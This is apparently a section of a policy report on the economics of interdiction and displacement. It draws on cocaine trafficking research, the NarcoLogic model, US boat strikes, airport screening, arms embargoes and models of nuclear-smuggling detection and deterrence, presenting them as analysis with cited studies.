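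Another problem is that IDA divides the supposed effect of all interdiction by its total cost, then uses that average to predict what additional spending would achieve. Even if the whole programme did cut consumption by 30 percent, another $60 million might do far less than the average $60 million already spent.

### Having a ban and adding to it

The average effect of enforcement is its total effect divided by its total cost. The marginal effect is what a little more enforcement adds. Suppose, hypothetically, that a ban and ordinary policing raise the price of a drug from $10 to $100, and that doubling the policing raises it to $105. The policy as a whole has a large effect, but the added policing has very little.

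Cocaine seems to be like this. Caulkins and Reuter note that a courier company would carry a kilogram of legal goods from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50, while moving a kilogram of cocaine added about $13,500 to its price. Illegality also prevents dealers from using machines, keeping large stocks or going to court when someone robs them. Most researchers agree that prohibition raises prices a lot, though the 2001 National Research Council volume cites an estimate by the economist Jeffrey Miron that illegal cocaine costs at most two or three times what it would in a legal market.

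There is much less support for adding more enforcement. Pollack and Reuter (2014), in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, reviewed the research and found little evidence that a higher risk of arrest, prison or seizure raises prices, and a modest amount of weak evidence that it doesn't. The studies were few and had serious problems, so they don't prove that tougher enforcement fails. Pollack and Reuter still thought the evidence justified less spending on enforcement in some rich countries, given what mass imprisonment costs. Caulkins and Reuter had earlier suggested that the United States could halve its number of drug prisoners without large adverse effects.

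Nearly all of this evidence comes from large, established markets, and a new market may be easier to suppress. If the number of dealers grows tenfold while police resources grow fivefold, each dealer's risk halves. With only a few dealers, the same police can make selling very dangerous, and buyers have trouble finding a seller. In most of the models that Caulkins and Reuter discuss, growth becomes hard to stop once a drug reaches just a tenth or a fifth of its eventual level of use. They suspect that enforcement has kept several drugs from becoming popular. But a market that never formed leaves no price data, and the drugs may just have been unappealing.

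### From drug sellers to one-time attackers

Kleiman, Reuter and Caulkins (2002), in *The "War on Terror" and the "War on Drugs"*, asked which of these lessons applied to terrorism. They argued that even if the war on drugs had failed, efforts against terrorists need not fail too. A trafficker who loses a shipment can pay for the next one out of sales. An attack costs terrorists money and earns them none, so they must cover a loss from whatever funds they have.

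A small increase in costs may still not stop attackers. Kleiman and colleagues put the cost of the September 11 attacks at about half a million dollars, or nine minutes of revenue in the US cocaine market. A group that can raise that much won't give up if the price of one supply doubles from $5,000 to $10,000. Controls are more effective when they target a *chokepoint*, a material, tool or service that an attacker needs and cannot easily replace. Coca leaf is a poor chokepoint because so many farmers can grow it.

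Terrorists are also harder to replace than drug dealers. More than a million Americans sold cocaine in a year, and when police arrest one dealer, customers go to another. No similar demand draws in new terrorists. Kleiman and colleagues thought a terrorist group might take a long time to replace, or never be replaced, because it has to bring together money, materials, technical knowledge, organisation and people willing to kill. They thought the largely successful campaign against the American Mafia was a better precedent than drug enforcement. That campaign targeted particular organisations and their members instead of trying to end gambling or prostitution.

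Traffickers also get a lot of practice. Caulkins and Reuter report some reason to think that smugglers are especially likely to be arrested the first few times they use a new route or tactic. A trafficking organisation can survive those early losses and then make hundreds of successful trips, but someone planning a single attack may never get past the early stage. A group with a state sponsor or a steady income, or one that mounts a long campaign as the IRA did, is closer to the trafficker in all these respects. A control that works against a lone attacker may only slow such a group down.

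Other differences favour the attacker. Around 300 tonnes of cocaine entered the United States each year despite the patrols, and a few grams of an infectious agent would be much harder to find. Kleiman and colleagues also note that stopping 90 percent of drugs at the border would be a spectacular success, while letting 10 percent of major terrorist attacks succeed would be a disaster. Border searches are therefore likely to catch a smaller share of infectious agents than of drugs, even though they need to catch a larger share. But stopping a weapon is worth far more than seizing a load of cocaine if the attacker can't get another weapon.

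The advice to settle for moderate enforcement does not directly apply when a single success is catastrophic. Extra drug enforcement achieves little partly because other dealers take over the customers of imprisoned dealers. Where nobody replaces the people who are stopped, an extra barrier can cut the chance of success by a large fraction, provided it doesn't share the weaknesses of existing barriers.

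The advantage of acting while numbers are small applies better to terrorism, since a fixed number of investigators can put far more pressure on a dozen plotters than on a million dealers. The smugglers' fear of informants also applies better. Undercover work makes all dealers suspicious of strangers, including those the police have never heard of, and Kleiman and colleagues thought it might hamper cooperation between terrorist cells in the same way. Long prison sentences are less promising, because some attackers expect to die.

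The effects of interdiction will be harder to measure for rare attacks than for drugs. Researchers have decades of drug prices from undercover purchases, and they still disagree about what additional enforcement achieves. Attacks have no market price, and years without one are weak evidence that interdiction works. The number of items confiscated would be a poor substitute for the interdiction rate, and it would also help to know how long attackers take to replace what they lost.

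## How smugglers and attackers go round a control

When a control leads smugglers or attackers to switch to another route, supplier, method or target, criminologists call it *displacement*. A trafficker who loses a boatload of cocaine to a naval patrol can send the next one closer to the coast. A militia turned away by one arms dealer can buy from another, much as someone refused by one AI model may try a different one. Hijackers who can't get guns past an airport checkpoint may kidnap people instead, and a gunman who finds an embassy too well guarded may wait outside a diplomat's house.

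A control has not stopped an attempt if the attacker goes round it and succeeds. If a checkpoint turns back 90 percent of the people who try to pass it, but nearly all of them get through somewhere else, its interdiction rate is close to zero.

The value of a control depends on how much worse the attacker's next-best option is. In Bunn's example of nuclear terrorism, theft with insiders works 30 percent of the time, theft by outsiders and black-market purchase 20 percent each, and a gift or sale by a state 5 percent. If every group picks the most promising way still open to it, ending insider theft cuts the chance of getting material from 30 to 20 percent. Ending theft by outsiders as well adds nothing, because buying on the black market works just as often. Closing the black market too brings the chance down to 5 percent. Someone who evaluated the second measure by itself would see no benefit,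 even though the third would achieve nothing without it.

The next-best option may also do less harm. Say the blocked option would have succeeded with chance p and done harm H, and the next-best option succeeds with chance p′ and does harm H′. If a share d of the blocked attackers switch, closing the first option removes this fraction of the expected harm:

1 − d × p′H′ / (pH)

If a control makes 20 percent of attackers give up and the rest switch to a method that is half as likely to work and a quarter as harmful, it removes 90 percent of the expected harm, even though most attackers carry on. A control can also increase expected harm if it pushes attackers towards something worse.

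### The NarcoLogic model

Route displacement is easiest to study in the cocaine trade, where it has gone on for decades. In *Modeling cocaine traffickers and counterdrug interdiction forces as a complex adaptive system*, Magliocca, McSweeney and colleagues (2019) built NarcoLogic, an agent-based model that covers Central America in the years up to 2014. In an agent-based model, simulated actors follow simple decision rules, and researchers look at the pattern that emerges.

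In the model, two competing trafficking organisations choose which places to send cocaine through. At each place, a local group buys the drug and sells it to groups further north, where the price is higher. A single interdiction force represents all the police and military units in the region. In the standard version, it can patrol 125 stretches of route a month.

Each simulated month, the organisations pick the places where they expect the most profit. The interdiction force patrols the stretches where it thinks its chances are best, and traffickers lose any shipment they send along a patrolled stretch. The groups at both ends then update their estimate of the risk, which in the basic version is the number of seizures so far plus 2, divided by the number of months plus 2.5. The estimate for an untried route starts at 80 percent. After ten months, it is 16 percent if there were no seizures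 and 24 percent if there was one. Traffickers can therefore come to trust a route just because nobody patrolled it.

The organisations also compare the value of the month's losses with the most they are willing to lose. If losses are twice that limit, they open two new places and steer shipments away from the risky ones. If losses are below the limit, they drop the riskiest places and concentrate on the rest, because every extra middleman takes a share of the profit.

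The simulated traffic first went straight to the northern countries, which meant few middlemen to pay but long journeys that were easy to intercept. After seizures, it moved south in shorter hops and reached Panama between 2006 and 2008. Real traffic also moved south. The model reproduced the previously described "balloon effect", in which traffic squeezed out of one area grows in another, and "cockroach effect", in which it scatters into many small routes.

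In a second version, Magliocca and colleagues removed the two organisations and left the local groups to decide for themselves. In that version, no cocaine moved through some remote areas that real traffickers used. Each local group knew only about its neighbours, so none could see that a longer and more expensive detour was worth taking. Much of the traffickers' resilience in the model came from having someone who could see the whole network, and a lone attacker usually has nobody like that.

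More patrols increased the volume seized, but the total value seized did not rise significantly above the standard case, and the number of active places did not fall. Magliocca and colleagues concluded that trafficking is as widespread as it is *because of* interdiction. They point out that the transit zone, the area cocaine crosses between South America and the United States, grew from 2 to 7 million square miles between 1996 and 2017. A fleet of constant size would have had 71 percent less capacity per square mile.

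That conclusion goes beyond what the simulations show. The researchers took the total amount of cocaine entering the network from government estimates, so patrols in the model could move the trade but not shrink it. They also tuned the model on some of the same regional data they later compared it with, and they left the effect of relaxing interdiction for later work. NarcoLogic is good evidence about where traffickers go when patrols arrive, but much weaker evidence about how many would be trafficking without patrols.

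The real interdiction force was also very thin. McSweeney's *Reliable drug war data* describes a US government database of known cocaine shipments in the transit zone, which officials from many agencies check every three months. In fiscal year 2018, the United States and its partners intercepted 6 percent of the shipments they knew about. The true share was probably lower, since the total leaves out undetected shipments. The official goal in 1989 was to intercept half of incoming cocaine within ten years.

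### Strikes on boats since 2025

In September 2025 the US military began destroying boats it suspected of carrying drugs, instead of stopping them and arresting the crews. Secretary of State Marco Rubio defended the change by saying that traffickers had already "baked in" the loss of perhaps 5 percent of their shipments (Fortune, 2025). Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) counts 73 disclosed strikes up to 30 November 2026. The Washington Office on Latin America (WOLA), a human rights group, counts 249 people killed or presumed dead, according to *US Boat Strike Kills Six After Month-Long Pause*. Many legal analysts call the strikes executions without trial.

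Traffickers adapted to the US boat strikes, according to the best evidence on the strikes' effect, a Washington Post investigation that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished as *67 boat strikes. 221 dead. The cocaine hasn’t slowed, officials report* (2026). An assessment by the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which the Post obtained, found higher cocaine prices and disrupted routes two months into the campaign. Prices then returned to their earlier level. Traffickers had turned to larger boats, stayed near coastlines where US forces were less likely to fire, and made more use of aircraft flying east to Guyana and Suriname. Pentagon officials told senators that the purity of seized cocaine was still high, which suggests that dealers were not short of supplies. President Trump, by contrast, has said repeatedly that the strikes cut drug trafficking by sea by 97 or 98 percent.

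Other figures also cast doubt on a 98 percent fall in cocaine moving by sea. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that cocaine still cost $60 to $100 a gram, about the same as before the first strike. WOLA's *Weekly U.S.-Mexico Border Update* (2026) found that cocaine seizures in the nine months to June 2026 were 5 percent higher at the Mexican border than a year earlier, and 2 percent lower across all US borders and coasts. Seizures depend on how hard officers look as well as on how much cocaine there is, so these numbers can't rule out a modest fall in the flow. Production was also at a record high, which could have hidden a small effect on price. But a 98 percent fall by sea is very hard to reconcile with roughly unchanged prices, purity and seizures.

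A Pentagon spokesman told the Post that adaptation by traffickers shows that the strikes are imposing "systemic friction". It probably does, but the friction has to be large to matter. In NarcoLogic, the assumed cost of moving a kilogram is $160 by sea and $3,486 by air. At those costs, switching from boats to planes would add about $3,300, less than 3 percent of the $122,000 that users paid for a pure kilogram in Caulkins and Reuter's figures. An Ecuadorian naval intelligence official told the Post that cartels do not mind paying five or even ten times more for freight.

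The strikes have also weakened another control, the use of informants. A DEA official told the Post that investigators were pulling low-level informants out of the field so that US forces would not kill them. The imprisoned smugglers interviewed by Layne and colleagues had feared informants most.

Cocaine smuggling in Europe was displaced in a similar way, though no missiles were used. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes a Financial Times report that traffickers responded to tighter controls at major ports by dropping cocaine at sea for speedboats to collect. Street prices fell 18 percent between 2014 and 2024 while purity rose 44 percent, so a pure gram cost about 43 percent less.

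### Metal detectors and hijackings

Terrorists can change the kind of attack as well as the route. American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in early 1973. The economist William Landes found far fewer hijackings over the next three years, according to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*. Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) compared four policies against terrorism, including tougher laws and the 1986 US air strike on Libya, and found that metal detectors were the most successful.

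Counting only hijackings misses any other attacks that would-be hijackers turned to. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) used quarterly counts of several kinds of transnational attack from 1968 to 1988 to check whether one kind rose as another fell. Their model, a vector autoregression, relates the number of attacks of each kind to recent numbers of every kind, and they added terms for the dates when policies began. Metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but kidnappings, assassinations and sieges in which attackers barricaded themselves in with hostages all increased. The University of Alabama's account describes a one-for-one switch from hijacking to other complicated operations such as kidnapping.

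The evidence for an exact one-for-one switch is weaker than the evidence that hijackings fell. Airports introduced screening at about the same time, and anything else that encouraged kidnapping in the 1970s would look like displacement in these data. Many American hijackers were also not terrorists, and those who only wanted to get to Cuba had little reason to take up kidnapping. Still, Sandler, Enders and Cauley (1990) also found that other hostage-taking rose as hijackings fell, in *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism*. They detected no effect from international agreements against terrorism.

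Screening can save lives even if every group it stops switches to another kind of attack. If ten groups each hijack a plane with 100 hostages and kill one hostage in fifty, 20 people die. If screening stops eight of those groups and each kidnaps two people instead, there are still ten attacks, but the number of hostages falls from 1,000 to 216. Even if the kidnappers kill one in four of their victims, 8 people die in total, four in the kidnappings and four in the two remaining hijackings.

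Screening passengers with metal detectors could have been worse than no screening if the same groups had switched to putting bombs in luggage. The bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 killed 270 people, so one such attack would kill more people than screening saved in the example. A metal detector does little against a bomb in the hold, so airports needed separate controls on luggage to keep bombings difficult.

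### Chokepoints in the arms trade

Arms traffickers deal in both widely available weapons and ones that very few people can get. Only weapons that are hard to replace can serve as chokepoints.

In most of the world, trying to stop attackers by controlling rifles and pistols is hopeless. The Small Arms Survey, a research group in Geneva, estimated that there were about a billion firearms worldwide in 2017, about 857 million of them owned by civilians. Guns last for decades, and a buyer refused by one government can turn to another government, a dealer or a looted armoury.

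Suppliers evade embargoes on whole countries. In 2021 a UN panel of experts called the arms embargo on Libya "totally ineffective", because several foreign states were openly supplying the two sides. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Eliana La Ferrara looked for less open violations by studying how arms manufacturers' share prices responded to eighteen events that suddenly changed the intensity of fighting in countries under embargo. Worse fighting should benefit a company that sells illegally but not one that obeys the embargo. They found no significant effect across all companies, but a large one for companies based in countries where illegal trading was likely to bring lighter penalties and less damage to their reputation. This evidence is indirect, but it fits supplier displacement well, in which the trade moves to wherever sellers have least to lose by breaking the rules.

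An embargo that smugglers evade can still restrict heavy weapons. The UN embargo of 1991 covered all of Yugoslavia, and during the Bosnian war it hurt the Bosnian government most, since Bosnian Serb forces had inherited much of the Yugoslav army's equipment. The government smuggled in plenty of light weapons, some of them from Iran through Croatia, but it remained badly short of tanks and artillery. The embargo therefore had a large effect, though many people thought it helped the wrong side.

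Home-made guns weaken controls on small arms further. American police sent federal agents 1,629 suspected home-made firearms for tracing in 2017 and 19,273 in 2021, although part of that rise may reflect better reporting. In 2022 a man killed the former Japanese prime minister Shinzo Abe with a gun he had built himself, in a country with some of the strictest gun laws in the world. His gun was adequate for killing one person at close range. Home-made weapons were much less adequate in the German city of Halle in 2019, where a man armed largely with them tried to massacre the worshippers in a synagogue. He failed to get through the door, his guns repeatedly jammed, and he killed two people outside. He might have killed many more with better weapons, although the door probably mattered just as much.

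Shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles are a much better chokepoint. Only a few dozen countries have ever made them, amateurs cannot build a good one, and old missiles deteriorate. In 2004 the audit office of the US Congress put the world's stock at 500,000 to 750,000, most of it in government arsenals. That is less than one missile for every thousand firearms. The US State Department counted about 40 civilian aircraft hit since the 1970s, mostly in war zones. About 28 crashed, killing more than 800 people. The average of about 29 deaths per crash suggests that many of the aircraft were small or carried cargo.

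Governments have tried to reduce the number of missiles that attackers could get. The CIA gave Afghan fighters more than 2,000 American Stinger missiles in the 1980s and later tried to buy back the unused ones. The journalist Steve Coll reported in *Ghost Wars* that around 600 were still missing in 1996, and that the agency was paying $80,000 to $150,000 for each one it recovered. Buying missiles back takes them off the market, but every holder also learns what a missile is worth. Destroying surplus stock avoids this problem. By 2011 the State Department had helped more than 30 countries destroy over 32,000 missiles. That was only about 4 to 7 percent of the estimated world stock, but the programme concentrated on missiles that were poorly guarded or no longer needed, which traffickers are most likely to get.

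The collapse of one state can undo a lot of this work. Libya had acquired about 20,000 of these missiles before its government fell in 2011, and US officials said a few months later that teams had secured around 5,000 missiles and components. Fighting had destroyed some of the others, but nobody knew how many had gone missing.

Attackers who obtain a scarce weapon can still fail with it and do more harm with an ordinary one. In 2002 attackers fired two missiles at an Israeli airliner leaving Mombasa in Kenya with more than 250 people on board. Both missed. The same morning, their associates drove a car bomb into a nearby hotel and killed 13 people. The missiles would have killed more people if they had worked.

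The small number of missile attacks on airliners doesn't prove that the controls worked, since few groups may have wanted to attack airliners this way. Attackers can also avoid missile controls by using another weapon. In 2015 a bomb destroyed a Russian airliner over Egypt's Sinai peninsula and killed all 224 people on board. The Islamic State's local branch, which claimed the attack, had already shot down an Egyptian military helicopter with a shoulder-fired missile. Against an airliner at cruising height, the better weapon was a bomb on board, which missile controls could not stop.

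### When displacement defeats a control

Displacement cancels a control when attackers have another way to do equal harm, can find it quickly, and can afford the extra cost. Cocaine traffickers meet all three conditions. They have thousands of miles of coast to use, send enough shipments to learn from the ones they lose, and have a profit margin that can absorb a twentyfold rise in transport costs.

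The control keeps part of its value if the attacker's alternative is slower, less reliable or more likely to expose them. These drawbacks matter most to someone planning a single attack, who can't learn a new route by trial and error as a smuggler can. Some attackers will also give up instead of switching. Even in the cocaine trade, a senior Colombian official told the Post that the boat strikes had a "dissuasive effect", though only on one type of transport.

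A control can be worth a great deal even if nearly all attackers switch to another method, as long as that method cannot do harm on the same scale. Suppose ten groups would each have had a 10 percent chance of killing 100,000 people with a nuclear weapon. A control puts the weapon out of reach, and all ten set off truck bombs that kill 200 people each. The expected number of deaths falls from 100,000 to 2,000, but the expected number of successful attacks rises from one to ten. Someone who counted only attacks would therefore conclude that the control had made things much worse.

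This holds only if the control covers every practical way of causing the catastrophe. If guards protect one uranium store but leave an equally useful one open, attackers can still seek a nuclear weapon by going to the open one. A second set of guards would then do more good at the open store than at the guarded one.

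## What nuclear smuggling shows about deterrence

A border search can prevent a nuclear attack without finding anything, because a group that expects to lose its weapon on the way may never send it. This is deterrence by denial, which works by making failure more likely. Deterrence by punishment relies on the threat of later consequences, such as prison for the smugglers or war against a government that supplied them. Physical interception stops an attempt whether or not the smuggler feared a search.

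A search that finds 60 percent of smuggled material cuts successful smuggling by more than 60 percent if it also deters some people from trying.

### One weapon or many loads

A cocaine trafficker can afford to lose most shipments. At the prices Caulkins and Reuter reported, sales in Los Angeles would cover what the drugs cost in Colombia, excluding smugglers' pay, even if officers seized six loads in seven. Thompson (2021), in *Validating Deterrence Models for Scanning Technologies*, therefore says a drug organisation fails when it loses so many loads that its profits become too low, while someone making a single trip with nuclear material fails if officers detect that trip.

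A group with only one weapon can't make up for its loss on a later trip. If caught, it would lose the weapon, probably the people carrying it, and perhaps the rest of the organisation if they talked. The risk it would accept also depends on what else it could do with the weapon. If the group values an attack on a nearer, less guarded city half as much as one across the border, it should risk the border only if its chance of getting through is above 50 percent. A group with no other use for the weapon might try at almost any odds. Fear of losing a weapon can therefore protect one country by moving the attack to another.

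### What portal monitors can and can't do

A radiation portal monitor usually has two detectors on either side of a traffic lane. It detects radiation from passing vehicles and cargo, and officers pull aside anything that sets it off and inspect it with handheld equipment. Thompson counts about 4,000 of these monitors at more than 500 border crossings under a single American programme with over 60 partner countries.

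The monitors can detect only material that passes them, and some dangerous material is hard to detect even then. Thompson's rough estimates of the chance that a monitor detects a source range from 20 percent to near certainty, depending on the material and its packaging. In *Preventing the Importation of Illicit Nuclear Materials in Shipping Containers*, Wein called for a practical and reliable way to detect highly enriched uranium, one of the two main materials for nuclear weapons.

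Harmless sources of radiation, such as ceramics, some fertilisers and recent hospital patients, can also set off an alarm. If 1 percent of 12 million harmless containers did so, officers would have 120,000 false alarms to resolve, and they would learn to expect an innocent explanation.

Thompson's model of a checkpoint multiplies three probabilities: that a monitor is present, that it detects the material, and that the closer inspection then finds it. If these are 80, 90 and 50 percent, the checkpoint catches 36 percent of smugglers. A monitor that always detected the material would raise that only to 40 percent.

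*How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bomb Detectors* (Edwards, 2006) describes a covert test run in December 2005 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. Detectors alerted inspectors to the nuclear material, but the undercover teams still got it past inspection and into the United States. In tests published in 2007, GAO investigators carried a bag standing in for radioactive material across unguarded stretches of the Canadian border, and nobody stopped them. These tests are too few to give a failure rate, but they show that better detectors alone would not have been enough to stop the teams.

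### The last gap in the border

Unguarded stretches matter most when attackers know where to find them. *A strategic analysis of stationary radiation portal monitors and mobile detection systems* (Coogan, Marianno and Charlton, 2019) simulated a well-funded group trying to reach a target inside a network loosely based on a state's roads. Each fixed monitor missed only 2 percent of the material that passed it. The group knew where all the fixed monitors were and used that knowledge to choose its route. It couldn't tell where the mobile detectors were, because they travelled in ordinary-looking vehicles on the main roads inside the border.

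| Defence | Attackers' success rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed monitors, eight gaps | 100% |
| Fixed monitors, one gap | 97% |
| Fixed monitors, no gaps | 2% |
| Eight gaps, one mobile detector | 80% |
| Eight gaps, two mobile detectors | 63% |
| Eight gaps, three mobile detectors | 49% |

Almost all the benefit came only when the last of the eight gaps was closed. Coogan and colleagues thought a border without gaps was unrealistic and recommended mobile detectors. In TEES's *NSSPI student evaluates options for effective border monitoring* (2018), a university news story, Coogan said fixed systems might work against opportunists but not against a more serious adversary.

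Much of this result comes from the study's assumptions. The simulated attackers knew everything about the fixed monitors and nothing about where the mobile ones were. A real group might not know which crossings had detectors and might be mistaken about a gap. The study also left out ordinary police work and didn't compare costs. Placement made a large difference too. With a single mobile detector, attackers succeeded 67 percent of the time when it was in the best position and 94 percent when it was in the worst. If the detector worked only a tenth as well as a fixed monitor, their average success rate was 98 percent.

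### How many containers to inspect

Haphuriwat, Bier and Willis (2011), in *Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight*, asked whether the United States could deter nuclear smuggling without inspecting every container. They modeled the problem as a two-player game. The defender first chooses how many containers to inspect and whether to threaten retaliation after a successful attempt, a failed one, or both. The attacker sees these choices and then decides whether to send a bomb.

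Let D be the chance that inspectors find the bomb, which is the share of containers they inspect multiplied by the chance that an inspection finds a bomb if it is there. Let V be what a successful attack is worth to the attacker, and a the cost of getting and smuggling the bomb. Retaliation costs the attacker R after a success and F after a failure. The attacker's expected gain is

(1 − D)(V − R) − DF − a

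The attacker stays at home if this is zero or less. When V − R is greater than a, solving for D gives the smallest chance of discovery that deters the attack:

D = 1 − (a + F) / (V − R + F)

*Modeling Credible Retaliation Threats in Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons* (Shan and Zhuang, 2014) lists the values that Haphuriwat and colleagues used. Their best estimate of *V*, the damage the bomb would do, was $3 trillion, and they estimated *a* at $500 million to $1 billion. The table uses $1 billion for *a*.

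| Retaliation | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|
| None | 99.97% |
| Costs the attacker $2.98 trillion after a success | 95% |
| The same, plus $50 billion after a failure | 27% |

Without retaliation, inspectors would have to open practically every container and almost never miss a bomb. With both threats, they could inspect 27 percent of containers if they never missed a bomb, or 54 percent if they missed half. Haphuriwat and colleagues concluded that nearly complete inspection is likely to be necessary unless the attacker also faces costly retaliation, and that retaliation policy may matter more than the percentage of containers inspected.

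The general conclusion is more reliable than the 27 percent, which depends on retaliation cancelling almost the whole value of the attack. Nobody knows what an attack is worth to terrorists to within 3 percent, and small differences change the result a lot. If retaliation cost the attacker $2.9 trillion instead of $2.98 trillion, the chance of discovery would have to be 66 percent. Above $3 trillion, the threat of retaliation would be enough to deter the attack without any inspections.

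The case for near-total inspection also depends on assuming an unusual attacker, one who would pay $1 billion for a 1 in 3,000 chance of success. Few groups could afford that even once. A 90 percent chance of discovery would deter a group that valued success at ten times the cost of trying, even without retaliation. If the group valued success at only twice the cost, a 50 percent chance would be enough.

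Inspecting too few containers to deter an attacker can still find a bomb. If someone is certain to send a bomb in one of 12 million containers and it would cause $3 trillion in damage, each additional inspection reduces the expected damage by $250,000, provided that inspections never miss. Haphuriwat and colleagues put the cost of an inspection at about $30, so inspection is worth its cost if the chance of an attempt is more than about 1 in 8,000 a year, even if it deters nobody. Wein estimated that a high chance of detecting a plutonium weapon would cost several billion dollars a year, or about ten times as much per container. At that cost, the chance of an attempt would have to be nearer 1 in 1,000 for inspection to be worthwhile. The benefit would shrink if attackers could use a fishing boat instead.

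Retaliation is harder to promise credibly than inspection, because a government may not want to carry out the threat once the attack is over. Shan and Zhuang added a third stage in which the defender decides, after an attack, whether to retaliate. The defender retaliates only if doing so costs less than the reputation it would lose by backing down plus any public approval it would gain by keeping its word. With the original cost estimates, full inspection is always necessary if the attacker doesn't believe the defender will retaliate after a successful attack.

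Terrorists may have no territory to bomb, so Shan and Zhuang discuss Levi's proposal to threaten the country the weapon came from, which investigators might identify from the debris. This could deter a government from giving a weapon away. But the threat would be much less believable against a country whose weapon was stolen, and it would give that country a reason to hide the theft. Deliberate transfer was also the least promising route in Bunn's example.

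### When real smugglers give up

Thompson looked for evidence of what smugglers actually do, rather than deducing what a calculating attacker would do, as in the container game. An earlier report under the same title, Thompson (2020), reviews mathematical forms of the *deterrence function*, which gives the share of planned attempts that go ahead at each chance of detection. In one common form, everybody tries when the chance of detection is below a lower threshold, and nobody does when it is above an upper one. Thompson tentatively put these thresholds at 40 and 70 percent for nuclear and other radioactive material.

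Suppose 100 people are planning to smuggle, and the share who give up rises steadily between those thresholds. (Thompson had no evidence about what happens in between.) With a 30 percent chance of detection, all 100 try and 70 get through. With a 55 percent chance, 50 try and about 22 get through, compared with 45 if nobody had been deterred. A modest improvement to a partial control can therefore stop many more smugglers, but only if the chance of detection is already close to the level that starts to deter people.

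The thresholds of 40 and 70 percent come mainly from a psychological model of how people weigh gains against losses, and the evidence for them is thin. Thompson found 64 cases of people taking such material across a border and could analyse 56. About 25 dated from before 2004, when there were few detectors. In roughly 20 of the later cases, the smugglers might have expected a substantial chance of getting caught, but 11 of those had another explanation, such as a bribed official. Even in the remaining nine, the smugglers may have been unaware of the detectors or counted on bribery.

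Most of these smugglers also wanted money, and hoped to make tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars in places where people typically earned less than $5,000 a year. Convicted couriers usually got two to four years in prison. Someone who wants to use a bomb might accept a higher risk of being caught than these smugglers did, or insist on a lower one if there is only one bomb. Deterring sellers is useful in either case, because a group that can't steal material itself needs a willing supplier.

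Monitors have changed smugglers' plans in at least one known case. Thompson cites an example from a 2016 GAO report in which monitors led two people carrying radioactive caesium to avoid an official crossing and take a longer, more difficult route. The monitors displaced the attempt but did not stop it, and the authorities caught the two people later.

### What the trafficking record leaves out

The main international record is the Incident and Trafficking Database of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to which governments report voluntarily. It contains 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) says 359 of them were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use. According to Nuclear Engineering International, another 1,120 were of unknown intent and 3,147 probably had no such connection,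 such as when someone threw a radioactive source out with scrap metal. Governments reported 236 incidents in 2025, up from 147 in 2024, but most of the increase came from late reports of older cases.

Very few trafficking incidents involve material usable in a nuclear weapon. IAEA (2019) lists 12 incidents with highly enriched uranium between 1993 and 2018, and two with plutonium, not counting neutron sources and smoke detectors. Most involved grams. In June 1994, according to Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents*, undercover police in Landshut, Germany, recovered less than one gram of highly enriched uranium. That December, Czech police found about 2.7 kilograms in a car in Prague. Nobody has reported a seizure of kilograms since 1994. Georgia seized about 170 grams in 2003 and about 80 grams in 2006. The man caught in 2006 had promised an undercover buyer more. The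 IAEA says some seized material appeared to be a sample from a larger stock.

The number of seizures is the number of smuggling attempts multiplied by the share that the authorities catch, but the database records only the seizures. Fourteen seizures could mean that the authorities caught nearly all of 15 attempts or only 10 percent of 140. As with cocaine, a higher count may only reflect better detection. For example, reports of stray radioactive material rose between 2003 and 2005 as countries installed more portal monitors.

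Smugglers who get caught are probably not typical, and the number of successful sales is unknown. The IAEA describes many traffickers as amateurs, which may be true of the whole trade or only of those who fail. Police posing as buyers made several of the best-known seizures. Those cases prove that people will offer uranium for sale, but not that any terrorist was looking for it.

Sometimes an undetected case comes to light only when somebody uses the material. *8 instances of radioactive material incidents in the UK since 2015* (Pashby, 2026) includes the murder of Alexander Litvinenko in London in 2006. His killers had brought radioactive polonium into the country undetected, and investigators learned of it because he fell ill. Uranium that is still hidden in a garage leaves no such evidence. Pashby also quotes the IAEA's finding that intent remains undetermined in 86.6 percent of known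 thefts.

### Does the absence of attacks show that controls work?

No terrorist group has ever set off a nuclear bomb. Controls may be part of the reason, but there would also have been no explosion if few groups wanted a bomb, if building one was too hard for them, or if they had been unlucky. Smaller attacks that only spread radioactive material are a separate matter. *Radiological and nuclear threats are no longer hypothetical. Europe needs to respond* (Walla, 2026) describes two radiological incidents in Europe on a single day.

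Suppose someone starts out thinking that three accounts are equally likely: many groups try but controls stop them, hardly any group tries, or many groups try and controls are weak. Suppose also that thirty years without an attack had a 90 percent chance under each of the first two accounts and a 10 percent chance under the third. After thirty years without an attack, the probability of each of the first two accounts rises from 33 to 47 percent. The absence of attacks is therefore good evidence against the third account, but it doesn't favor either of the first two over the other.

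Lack of interest is only part of the explanation, because Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear material. But Bunn counted so few known attempts that a period without a success is not very surprising. If there were four attempts and each had a 20 percent chance of success, there would be a 41 percent chance that all four failed.

The difficulty of getting a weapon explains more. Neither group is known to have had one, or enough material to make one, so border monitors apparently had no bomb to detect. Both groups might have failed even without the monitors. Their failure is little evidence of whether monitors would stop a more capable group, because the first real test would be a group that had already overcome the earlier barriers.

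A third possible explanation is that stocks became better guarded. This fits the end of kilogram seizures after 1994, about when the United States and Russia were starting to improve security at former Soviet nuclear sites. But Russia's economy and police also recovered over the following decade, which would have made theft less tempting and more dangerous, and smugglers may have become better at hiding. If better security is the explanation, then a control did work, but it was the guarding of stocks rather than searches at the border.

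Thompson's 2020 report draws a practical rule from this problem. If a model predicts smuggling and none occurs, we usually don't know why, so we can't conclude that anything deterred it. But if the model predicts that everyone will give up and officers then catch a smuggler, the model's threshold is too low. Quiet years are therefore less useful than evidence about particular decisions, such as what captured smugglers say about routes they rejected, or whether traffic moves when one crossing gets monitors before its neighbours. Covert tests are useful too, because the testers know how many attempts there were.

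### Guarding the source or searching in transit

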